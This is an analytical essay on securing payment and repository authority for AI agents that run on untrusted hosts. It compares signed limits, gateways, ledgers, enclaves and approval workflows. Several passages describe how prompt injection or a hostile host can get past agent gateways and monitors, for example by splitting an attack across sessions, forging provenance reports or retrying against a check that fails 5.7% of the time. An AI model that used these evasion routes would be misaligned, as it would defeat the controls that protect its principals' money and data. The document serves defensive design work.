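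Signing such a list is an old idea. *Algorithms and Approaches of Proxy Signature*, a survey, describes a mobile-agent scheme by Lee, Kim and Kim in which the customer signs requirements such as a price range, a date and delivery terms. Now, however, a language model often drafts the list. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AP2, points out that the protocol's signatures do not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. If the host runs the model that turns "Thursday" into a date, the traveller again needs a trusted screen to review the result.

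Some limits are easy to state but hard to enforce. The seller has to check a limit on departure time, as with AP2's checkout mandate, because a bank normally sees only the amount and the payee. A traveller dealing with a dishonest airline can rely on such a limit only if an independent party sees the signed itinerary before the payment is made.

Other limits depend on facts that the principal doesn't have yet. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) describe *Agent-Sentry*, a system that learns what an agent normally does and blocks departures from it. They criticise two standard sets of test tasks for including prompts such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". These prompts don't name the account to be paid, so the principal can't write it into a limit. Sequeira and Iqbal expect real users to name at least one sensitive detail themselves. A firm can also limit payments to a list of approved suppliers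 and let the agent choose among them. Zhou and Zhang likewise allow the agent to use a trusted directory to identify which permitted recipient the user meant, but they treat a request in a document to add a new recipient as a request for more authority.

### What tight limits cost, and what coarse ones miss

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, measured both problems. His design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. For each session, the gateway holds a signed record of the declared task, the budgets, and the permitted resources and types of action, and it blocks any call outside that record. He tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks.

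With the gateway in place, the task success rate of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.9 percentage points when every action that needed approval was refused, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. The largest drop in the stricter setting was in banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

Of 609 attempted attacks with a compromised model, 18 succeeded, and in 14 of those 18 the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task. If the user asks the agent to put a meeting in the calendar, a rule that permits "write to calendar" also permits the attacker's fake meeting. Finer categories would catch more of these attacks, but somebody has to define them for each kind of work.

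### Limits that disappear on the way

A principal can approve the right limits and still end up with a credential that omits them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to any recipient.

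The traveller faces the same risk when his six limits become a card token for "up to $500 at travel merchants". Zhou and Zhang express what is required as

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

where *P* is the policy the user approved, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E* everything those controls would let happen. The function α restates those effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The card token fails this test, because a $450 seat on the wrong day is among the effects it allows and not among those he approved.

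To make the comparison possible, they suggest that each tool have a description of what data it may read or send, who may receive that data, and what it may change elsewhere. A description that omits an effect would hide a violation, and a tool whose behaviour changes needs a new description even if its name stays the same.

### Where the check runs

A check that runs on the untrusted host cannot reliably enforce a limit, because the host can skip it, change the limits before it runs, or replace it with a program that always answers yes. An enclave on the host's machine, as in Omega, is an exception to the extent that its hardware stays secure. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, therefore requires each verifier to perform the checks that belong to its role rather than trust another party's claim that they succeeded.

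Many recent systems for controlling AI agents assume that their enforcement components are safe. Muruaga's trusted components include the identity provider, the component that makes each decision, the gateway that enforces it, the signed policy, the approval service and the log. He assumes an attacker can plant text in what the agent reads and take over one agent or tool completely, but cannot tamper with any of these components. If they all ran on flybynight.com's server, none of his guarantees would apply.

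Moving them to another machine restores some of the protection. To simulate a compromised model, one of his tests inserted the attacker's call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. Without a defence, the attacker's bank transfers succeeded in 75% of cases, password changes in 87.5%, and emails sending office data to an outsider in 90%. The gateway reduced all three rates to zero.

The email result would not hold on a hostile host. The gateway can block the message, but the data are already in the agent's memory, and the host can copy them out over its own connection.

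The transfer and password results would partly hold. If the bank accepts requests only from the gateway, every request the host sends to the bank gets checked. However, the gateway refused these calls because each formed a forbidden combination with an earlier action in the session, and a host can leave out the earlier action. Then only the limits on single actions apply: the permitted accounts, the budget, the declared task and the need for approval. Somebody other than the host must also open each session, because whoever opens it declares the task.

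Much less of *Agent-Sentry*'s protection would hold on an untrusted host. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that the code around the model, the system prompt and the tools are trustworthy, and that nobody alters outside content on its way to the agent. Their system judges a tool call mainly by where each value came from, for example whether an account number appeared in the user's request or in an email from a stranger. The agent reports these origins, and Agent-Sentry checks the reports against the text the agent retrieved, but a host can forge both.

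On the two standard test sets, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. Those figures apply to an honest host. A dishonest host could falsely report that the user had supplied flybynight.com's account number, and a checker running elsewhere would see nothing unusual. The list of recipients from earlier honest runs could usefully be moved to a service outside the host. That service can stop any payment to a recipient not on the list and ask the principal, regardless of what the host reports.

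Unlike a price limit, a check that is right most of the time also has a failure rate that an attacker can exploit by trying repeatedly. If 5.7% of attempts got through and each were independent, 50 attempts would give the host a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why a valid credential cannot keep a total

Suppose the traveller signs a $500 limit, and the host uses the agent's key to order a $480 seat from flybynight.com and a $490 seat from Delta. Each airline's bank checks the certificate, the expiry date and the price, and finds no problem. The traveller owes $970. Neither bank made a mistake, because the certificate contains the limit but no record of what the agent has spent. With ten relying parties, the same certificate could cost him $5,000, and *n* in the loss formula would have no upper limit.

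Honest agents can cause the same problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a task that allows one purchase, where an agent gives two helpers permission to buy one item each. Both helpers obey their limits, but together they buy two items. An agent may also order twice if the confirmation of its first purchase gets lost. Services usually detect repeat orders by an identifier that stays the same across attempts, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an AI agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order or switching tools, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat.

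The traveller could avoid shared records by dividing his $500 among named sellers in advance. If he allots $250 each to United and Delta, he can't lose more than $500, but he also can't buy United's $320 seat. Dividing a budget works better for many small purchases than for one large one.

### Single-use checks

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), all four of eBay, argue that AP2 does not require verifiers to remember which mandates they have accepted, so an attacker who finds one in a debugging log could reuse it until it expires. *Beyond the Mandate*, written six months later, does list single use among its requirements for AP2, meaning that a closed mandate may authorise only one execution.

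Their remedy is a verifier that sits in front of the merchant and performs four checks.

1. It verifies the signature.
2. It rejects the mandate if too much time has passed since its issue, by the verifier's own clock.
3. It computes hash(task, agent, merchant, scope) from the actual request and compares the result with the hash inside the mandate. A mandate meant for United therefore fails at flybynight.com.
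4. It looks up the mandate's random number in a register. If the number is new, the verifier records it and accepts the mandate in one indivisible step. Otherwise it refuses.

The register stays small because it can delete a number once the mandate is too old to pass the time check. In simulations, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. A comparison version that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none, as its design would suggest. Lan and colleagues used a mock merchant and assumed that nobody compromises the verifier.

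The checks prevent a host from using one signed order twice, but they don't limit how many orders it signs. A hostile host that has the agent's key can sign twenty closed mandates under one open mandate, each with a new random number, and all twenty pass because none has been used before.

### A ledger that reserves money first

To enforce a limit on total spending, someone has to record what the agent has spent, and each purchase has to be recorded before the next is checked. Suppose $500 remains and two orders for $320 each arrive at the same moment. If both sellers read the balance before either updates it, both will accept. Blackburn and colleagues mention this race among the ways a limit can fail even though each credential is authentic.

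ChainIT's protocol avoids it by reserving the money before it issues permission to pay.

1. The agent proposes an exact transaction, and the service hashes its details, including the payee, amount, currency and fees.
2. The service checks the transaction against the principal's current limits.
3. It checks the remaining budget and sets aside $320 in a single step, which leaves $180. A second order for $320 now fails.
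4. It issues a credential that works once, expires soon, and is valid only for this transaction and this reservation.
5. The payment system uses up the credential as it pays.

Blackburn and colleagues describe an architecture and give no test results, but reservations of this kind are well established in banking and databases. A hostile host can still misuse them by reserving $320 and never paying, which blocks the traveller's other agents. The ledger can release the money once the credential has expired. If it released the money sooner, the host could spend the same $320 twice.

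The ledger should count tickets as well as dollars. A $500 budget would cover two $240 seats, so the traveller needs a separate limit of one ticket for this trip. Each order has to be labelled with its trip.

Whoever keeps the ledger must be online for every purchase and sees all of them. The custodian of the second view could keep the ledger, as could the credential provider in AP2 if every payment goes through that provider. Neither would count a hotel booking that the traveller pays for on arrival, unless the hotel also checks the ledger before accepting the booking.

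### Accounts that enforce their own spending rules

On a blockchain, the account can keep the total. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that all those computers run with the same result. Anyone who holds the private key to an ordinary account on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain with smart contracts, controls that account. Xia and colleagues describe newer accounts that are themselves smart contracts and can apply their own rules before making a payment.

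The traveller's account could store the amount spent so far and accept a payment from the agent's key only if

spent + price ≤ $500

After the $320 payment to United, a second request for $320 fails because it would bring the total to $640, which is over the limit. The blockchain processes requests in a fixed order, so two requests can't both pass by being sent at the same time. The account can also give the agent a temporary key that stops working on Friday. A host that steals this key is subject to the same rules, and no bank or merchant has to check anything.

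Ethereum has two main standards for such accounts. ERC-4337 collects requests and runs them through a shared contract, and creating a simple account this way costs about 18 times as much in fees as an ordinary transfer. EIP-7702 adds code to an existing account. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis by Qi and others which found that the two standards together allow attacks that neither allows alone. Standards written for AI agents are less mature, and only 2 of the 13 that Xia and colleagues examined were final.

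The rule covers only money that leaves this account. It can't check whether the flight leaves on Wednesday unless a trusted source puts the departure date on the blockchain. The payments are usually final. On a public blockchain, flybynight.com can also read the account's rules and learn the $500 ceiling.

### Signatures that punish a second use

Kim's one-time proxy signature scheme needs no ledger. A host that signs twice under it exposes its private keys. *Efficient One-Time Proxy Signatures* (Wang and Pieprzyk, 2003) describes the scheme's purpose as limiting the delegate to a single signature.

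They also explain an older one-time signature by Lamport, which shows why it matters whose key is at risk. The signer picks two secret strings, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and publishes a hash of each. To sign the message "0", the signer reveals *x*₀, and to sign "1", reveals *x*₁. Anyone can check the revealed string against its hash. A signer who signs both messages reveals both strings, so anyone can then sign either message.

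If the traveller lent the airline flybynight.com a key of this sort, a second signature would let strangers sign in the traveller's name but would not harm the airline. The penalty deters a host only when it exposes a key that the host values, as in Kim's scheme, and even then it does not block the second purchase.

| Remedy | Same order sent again | New order that exceeds the total | What must be online |
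|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use check | Refused | Accepted | The verifier |
| Reservation ledger | Refused | Refused | The ledger |
| Smart-contract account | Refused | Refused | The blockchain |
| One-time proxy signature | Accepted, since it is the same signature | Accepted, but may expose the host's key | Nothing, though someone must compare signatures later |

A relying party that accepts one-time proxy signatures therefore still needs its own record of used orders. A principal who wants a firm cap needs either a ledger or a smart-contract account, though the other two are useful additions.

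### Permitted actions that do harm together

A cap on total spending can't prevent every loss that builds up over several steps. Suppose the traveller's agent may buy refundable tickets, cancel bookings and change the account that receives refunds. The host could use the agent to buy a $480 ticket, change the refund account to its own, and cancel the booking to collect the refund. The traveller would lose $480 even though every step was permitted and spending stayed under the $500 cap.

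*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that ordinary access control misses such sequences because it decides each request without regard to earlier ones. Muruaga's gateway tracks earlier actions in the session and refuses any action that would complete a pair on its list of forbidden pairs of action types. Here, the list would pair "change refund account" with "cancel booking".

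By his Theorem 4.7, this is enough if every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of actions and *X* contains such a pair for each outcome. No sequence of actions that the gateway admits can then produce a forbidden outcome. To reach one, the agent would have to perform both actions in some pair in *X*, but the gateway records the first action and refuses the second.

The theorem assumes that the list is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time. Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Muruaga tested its effect on 544 data-theft attempts from InjecAgent, another public set of attacks. All 544 counted as successes with no defence, and none did with the full list. When he removed a single pair from the list, about 217 (39.9%) succeeded.

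The gateway also has to classify each action correctly. In a third set of tests, 30% of the stealthy attacks succeeded because the test labels described two tools for exporting data as tools for writing it. If the host is hostile, both the labels and the list must come from somewhere else.

An attacker may also avoid a forbidden pair of actions by adding a step, such as copying a confidential document into a new file and then sending that file to a colleague. Muruaga handles this by forbidding sequences of three or more actions. The gateway stopped 23 of the 24 attack variants he designed to defeat his system. It missed the other because the attack was split between two sessions, and each session starts with an empty record.

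That gap is small when the threat is prompt injection, but large when the threat is a host that can rerun the agent at any time. To close it, the gateway would have to attach its record to the traveller's grant, so that all sessions under that grant share one history. Muruaga leaves tracking across sessions to future work.

A list of combinations doesn't help when one permitted action is harmful by itself. Of InjecAgent's 510 attacks that cause direct damage, 60.4% still succeeded with the full list in place, because each needed only one permitted call with bad details, such as the wrong recipient.

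### Passing authority to other agents

An agent may hand part of its work to a helper, perhaps on another machine. Muruaga's gateway gives the helper only the authority that the delegating agent has and the helper's role allows. If the traveller's agent may search, book and pay at United and Delta, and a helper's role covers searching and paying at Delta and Hilton, the helper may search and pay only at Delta. The helper is also bound by every forbidden combination on either the agent's list or the role's.

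His Theorem 4.6 concerns the "blast radius", the set of resources an agent can reach with the budget it has left. If *p*ᵢ is the agent at step *i* of the chain, then

BR(*p*ᵢ) ⊆ BR(*p*ᵢ₋₁)

A helper can never reach anything that the agent delegating to it could not. This result depends on counting the agent's earlier spending against the helper's limit. If the agent has spent $320 of $500, the helper starts with $180. Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result, but nobody has yet checked either theorem by machine.

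The theorem relates each agent only to the one directly above it, so it doesn't limit what two helpers can spend in total. If the agent has spent nothing and engages two helpers, each starts with $500 available. A hostile host can create as many helpers as the rules permit, so a shared ledger matters more as delegation spreads.

A principal may also want to control which machines can use the authority. In earlier mobile-agent schemes, any host that ran the agent could produce a valid signature. *Secure Mobile Agents with Designated Hosts* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2009) describes a scheme in which the principal signs a list of permitted hosts along with his requirements. The host adds its own signature to the agreement, and the relying party's check fails if that host is not on the list. For example, a customer could accept mortgage offers only from certain banks. A traveller could likewise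 leave flybynight.com off the list, although a listed host can still steer the agent.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, go further and attach conditions that the authorisation system checks when each action is taken, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". They object to ordinary access tokens because the contents stay fixed after issue, even if circumstances change. When the host is untrusted, the usefulness of a condition depends on who supplies the facts needed to check it. The relying party can read its own clock and demand an attestation, but a host that merely claims to be inside the company network may be lying.

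### Revoking authority when the host can delay messages

When the traveller changes his mind, a revocation notice sent through the host may never arrive. He has to send it from his phone directly to the ledger, the custodian or a public list of revoked grants, and the relying party has to check that source itself.

A relying party that checks the source for every order learns of the revocation at once, but must refuse all orders when the source is unreachable. It could instead accept a recent signed statement that the grant is still valid. If the statement is good for ten minutes from 14:00 and the traveller revokes the grant at 14:01, the host can still use the grant for nine minutes. Blackburn and colleagues base the choice on the transaction's risk, so a small payment to a familiar payee may rely on a stored statement while a large one needs a live check.

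The host can also prepare for revocation by signing thirty orders on Monday and submitting them on Tuesday, after the grant has been revoked, with Monday's date. The relying party should therefore ignore the date on the order and use its own clock to check that the grant is still valid when it is about to act. Revoking one grant may also not end a helper's access. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which an agent authorised by two independent sources keeps its access when one of them withdraws. A traveller who authorised the same agent twice would have to revoke both grants.

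How much a revocation achieves depends on how far the purchase has gone.

| State of the purchase | Effect of revoking |
|---|---|
| The host has not submitted an order | Relying parties refuse any later order |
| The seller has the order but has not acted on it | Stops the purchase only if the seller or bank checks again or accepts a cancellation |
| The order timed out and nobody knows the outcome | Blocks a second attempt, but the first may have succeeded |
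| The seller has issued the ticket | None; he needs a refund |
| The agent has sent his passport number | None |

When the outcome of a purchase is unknown, Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the service confirms what happened. The traveller's $320 therefore stays reserved in the ledger, and he should ask the airline himself, because the host may have made up the timeout it reported.

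## When an untrusted host is worth using, and with which design

The tightest controls on an agent's spending need a ledger, a custodian or a phone to be online when the agent buys. But if the traveller's phone can be online then, he could buy the ticket himself. In 2003, after surveying the ways an agent might pay on an untrusted host, Claessens and colleagues asked why it should pay there when the host could do the searching and the user could complete the purchase from his own machine.

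Their survey gives several reasons to run an agent on another machine. Connections at the time were slow and costly, mobile devices had little battery power, and some tasks, such as auctions, needed constant exchanges with a server. An agent that paid from another machine could also hide its user's location. But fast wireless connections were already arriving, and the survey left open whether the remaining advantages justified the security overhead.

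Signed limits and enclaves both let the agent finish the job on the host while the traveller is offline. With a custodian, the traveller takes the last step himself, which fits the 2003 advice. Anyone who relies on a cap has to compare it with the benefit of using the host.

### Which reasons still hold

Most travellers no longer need to use someone else's machine to save on connection costs, but the size of AI models is a newer reason to do so. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, far more than a phone has. Only the model has to run elsewhere, though. The traveller's phone can run the code that holds the keys and calls the tools, and send prompts to the model's vendor. A dishonest vendor could still bias the answers, but it would have no key to sign with.

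Long-running work is a better reason to use an untrusted host. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, that work overnight and return finished code for review by morning. A phone or a closed laptop is poorly suited to running such an agent, but its owner can usually rent a machine from an operator with no stake in the outcome instead of using the seller's.

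Speed seldom justifies moving the agent next to the seller. A signal in glass fibre needs at least 37 milliseconds to travel from San Diego to Washington and back, and real networks take perhaps twice that. The fastest model that Grigor and colleagues tested took 0.8 seconds to reply. Running on the airline's own server would therefore save less than a tenth of that reply time per round trip.

A platform could also admit only agents that run on its own servers. The traveller would then have to use a host that profits from the sale, but he could still collect offers through the platform's agent and pay from his phone.

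These are reasons to run an agent on someone else's machine, but none of them requires that machine to have the power to commit the principal. The case for giving it that power depends on the drawbacks of asking the principal first, since he may approve without looking or answer too late.

### How carefully people approve

Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls their growing inattention "approval fatigue". Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

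A controlled test provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, in which an automated check takes over most approvals. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

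People describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

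A study of everyday tasks comes closer to the traveller's position. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, with no real money at stake. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through an average of 40.3% of these. An unrequested call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed, raises that average, but about a third also approved a $25 lounge pass they had not asked for.

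Asking less often did not make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", but it suggests that fatigue is not the only problem. Users may approve an action that seems useful even when they have time to think.

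Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Part of the gap must be because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Even so, the gap supports Zhou and Zhang's suggestion to group related operations into one request with a clear scope.

A firm can measure how well its staff review requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers harmless but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they approve everything, the agent is acting with more autonomy than the firm's policy states.

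### What waiting costs

Most agents can wait for an answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied 20 deployed agents in detail and found that only 5 had to respond in real time. Some of the others processed requests in overnight batches. A person who is already at the screen adds little delay. In one set of web tasks reported by *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), the agent worked for 93.1 seconds on average and the person for 23.9 seconds.

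The delay grows when the person is away. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a simple model, which it has not tested on data. If the automated part of a case takes time *L*, a share *p* of cases needs no review, and a review takes time *W*, the average time is

*L* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose the agent takes two minutes, a review takes four hours, and one case in ten needs review. The average case then takes 2 + 0.1 × 240 = 26 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed would save one minute per case, while halving the number of reviews would save 12.

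Financial trading is the clearest case in which delay costs money. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which the agents that answer first get the best prices. Adjusting the balance between a model's speed and the quality of its answers raised daily yield by up to 26.52%. The simulation assumes this pricing rule, so the result shows how much speed matters under the rule, not how real markets behave.

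Existing systems built on language models are far too slow for the fastest trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists typical delays of under 0.0001 seconds for high-frequency trading, about one second for trading within a day, and about ten seconds for positions held for a day or longer. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 systems the paper reviews, takes more than four minutes to make a decision.

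### The designs compared

The table lists the main designs. "Live connection" means someone other than the host must be reachable while the agent works or when it commits.

| Design | What the host still controls | Who must be trusted | Live connection? | If the protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits signed into the agent's authority | Which permitted purchase to make, and how often | The relying party that checks the limits | Not to the principal | Purchases outside the limits go through |
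| Agents that only collect offers | Its own offer and what its agent sees | The principal's own computer | Yes, so the principal can pay | The principal sees false or missing offers |
| Custodian with approval of each operation | What it proposes and reports | The custodian and the approval screen | Yes, to both | An intruder in the custodian can take every credential |
| Votes or key shares on several hosts | One vote | Enough of the hosts | Yes, between hosts or to the merchant | Colluding hosts can commit the principal |
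| Encrypted program with an independent service | One choice of input per circuit | The service | Yes, to the service | The host can search for the price ceiling |
| Secure enclave | Outside inputs, network and restarts | The chip maker and whoever checked the code | Yes, for attestation and to detect old states | The host gets the secrets and the key |
| Execution trace with a notary | Which run to show, and when | The notary, the model's vendor and the tools | Yes, to the notary | A false record looks genuine |
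| Small purse | All the money in it | The issuer | Yes, to the issuer | The host may reach a larger account |
| Ledger or smart-contract account | Any permitted spending up to the total | The ledger or blockchain | Yes | Total spending has no limit |
| Delayed settlement or escrow | The purchase, until someone cancels it | The bank or escrow holder | Yes, for the warning and the cancellation | The money leaves before the principal objects |

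Claessens and colleagues concluded that the best practical solution would combine several methods. The last column can help in choosing them, because a second protection adds little if the same failure defeats both. An enclave works well with a spending cap at the bank, since stealing the enclave's key does not change the cap. A limit checked only by code inside the enclave would fail along with the enclave.

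### A single purchase

For a single air ticket, the traveller should approve the purchase himself. The host can search and prepare the order, but it gets no key. His phone requests a signed quote directly from another airline and shows it next to the host's proposal. If he approves the proposal, a custodian on a different machine makes one payment of the approved amount to the approved payee.

Each decision in Yan's study took about eight seconds, which is worth 7 cents if the traveller values his time at $30 an hour. Suppose a dishonest host would otherwise cost him $179 by selling him the $499 seat, and he would notice only 17% of the time, like Anthropic's testers early in a session. The approval would still pay for itself if one host in 450 were dishonest. The second quote should help him notice more often, and he has no reason to tire of reading requests when there is only one.

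If the principal will be out of reach when the purchase needs approval, he can sign limits in advance. They should specify the dates, allow only one ticket, and set a maximum price based on a fare from an independent source. A card issuer separate from the host should count the purchases.

The host can still hide a fare that the phone did not check. If the phone shows United's $320 quote while Delta is selling a similar seat for $290, the traveller may pay $30 too much and never learn of it. If good fares regularly disappeared before he could approve them, signed limits would be the better choice even for a traveller with a good connection.

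### A coding agent that needs repository access

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands over several hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user cannot start a large task and walk away if the agent must ask about every command and file change. Such approvals would not help much on a hostile host, because the host can run any command on its own machine without asking. The firm therefore has to control what its code repository accepts.

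The firm should therefore keep the repository token with a custodian on another machine and issue a standing grant that lets the agent read one repository and push changes to one new branch. A branch is a separate line of work that does not affect the main code until someone merges it. The repository service should enforce the same restriction, so that a mistake by the custodian does not let the agent change the main branch. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's own coding agent already has a similar limit, since it can push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the default one.

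A developer then reviews the finished changes and merges them from a machine the firm controls. This replaces hundreds of small approvals with one larger decision. The tests should also run on a machine the host does not control, because the host can fake their results. That machine must not hold company passwords, or pushing a branch could start an automatic job that exposes them to the new code.

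A standing grant is reasonable here because the firm can delete a bad branch, though it would be unwise for payments. SUDP adds negligible delay under such a grant. Broader restrictions can disrupt the agent's work more. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents ran under strict security rules, and 675 of 2,051 trials hit at least one block. Most of those trials involved attempts to reach the network. Network rules would restrain a prompt-injected agent but not a hostile host.

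Two uncapped losses remain. The host can copy all the code it reads, and it can plant a flaw that the developer overlooks. There is some reason to worry that review will miss such a flaw. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others, which found that developers merged changes written partly by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone. Stricter review of code that handles passwords or payments would reduce this risk but not remove it.

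This choice depends on how secret the code is. If the firm has already published the code, copying it does no harm, and a cheap host may be good enough. If the code is the firm's most valuable secret, the agent should run on the firm's own machines, or at least in an attested enclave at a large cloud company, because an enclave's slowdown does little harm compared with losing the code.

### An agent that trades continuously

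Nobody can approve every decision of an agent that trades around the clock. If it decides every ten seconds, it makes 8,640 decisions a day, and approving them at eight seconds each would take more than 19 hours. Trading is therefore the best case for letting an agent commit its principal while running on someone else's machine.

That machine need not belong to the exchange or the broker. A system that takes seconds or minutes to decide gains almost nothing from being close to the market. The trader can rent a confidential VM from a cloud company that has no stake in the trades and run the agent there. The broker, a separate company, should hold the account and enforce the limits:

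- The agent's key can trade but cannot withdraw money.
- It can trade only listed assets, at prices close to an independent market price.
- Each order has a maximum size, and each day has a maximum number of orders.
- Trading stops when the account has lost a set amount, and only the trader's phone can restart it.

The limit on the number of orders is easy to overlook. Suppose the account holds $10,000, trading stops after a loss of $1,000, and the agent may place orders of up to $1,000 at prices up to 0.5% worse than the market. A host that breaks into the enclave and trades against the agent can take $5 per order. At one order every ten seconds, it would reach the loss limit in about 33 minutes. A limit of 20 orders a day would extend that to ten days, which gives the trader time to notice.

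The remaining loss is about $1,000, or somewhat more if prices jump before the broker can stop trading. But a patient host could take money without ever reaching that limit. Suppose an honest agent would earn $2 a day on average, with ordinary swings of about $20 from day to day. A host that takes $2 a day leaves the balance roughly flat. The average result over *n* days still varies by about $20 / √*n* through luck alone, so the missing $2 becomes twice as large as that variation only when

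*n* = (2 × 20 / 2)² = 400

By then the trader has lost $800 in profit and has only moderate evidence that anything is wrong. The trader could also run a second copy of the agent on another host, with the same market data but no power to trade. Market swings would affect both copies, so a persistent difference between their decisions would show up much sooner, provided the model answers consistently enough.

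A strategy that depends on reacting within milliseconds would need a different design. *Agentic Trading* (2026) says that even lightweight language models take hundreds of milliseconds to reply and concludes that they must stay out of the fastest decisions. The trader would instead run a small program beside the exchange, with fixed rules and a small balance. The AI agent could run elsewhere and adjust the program's settings within a range that the broker enforces.
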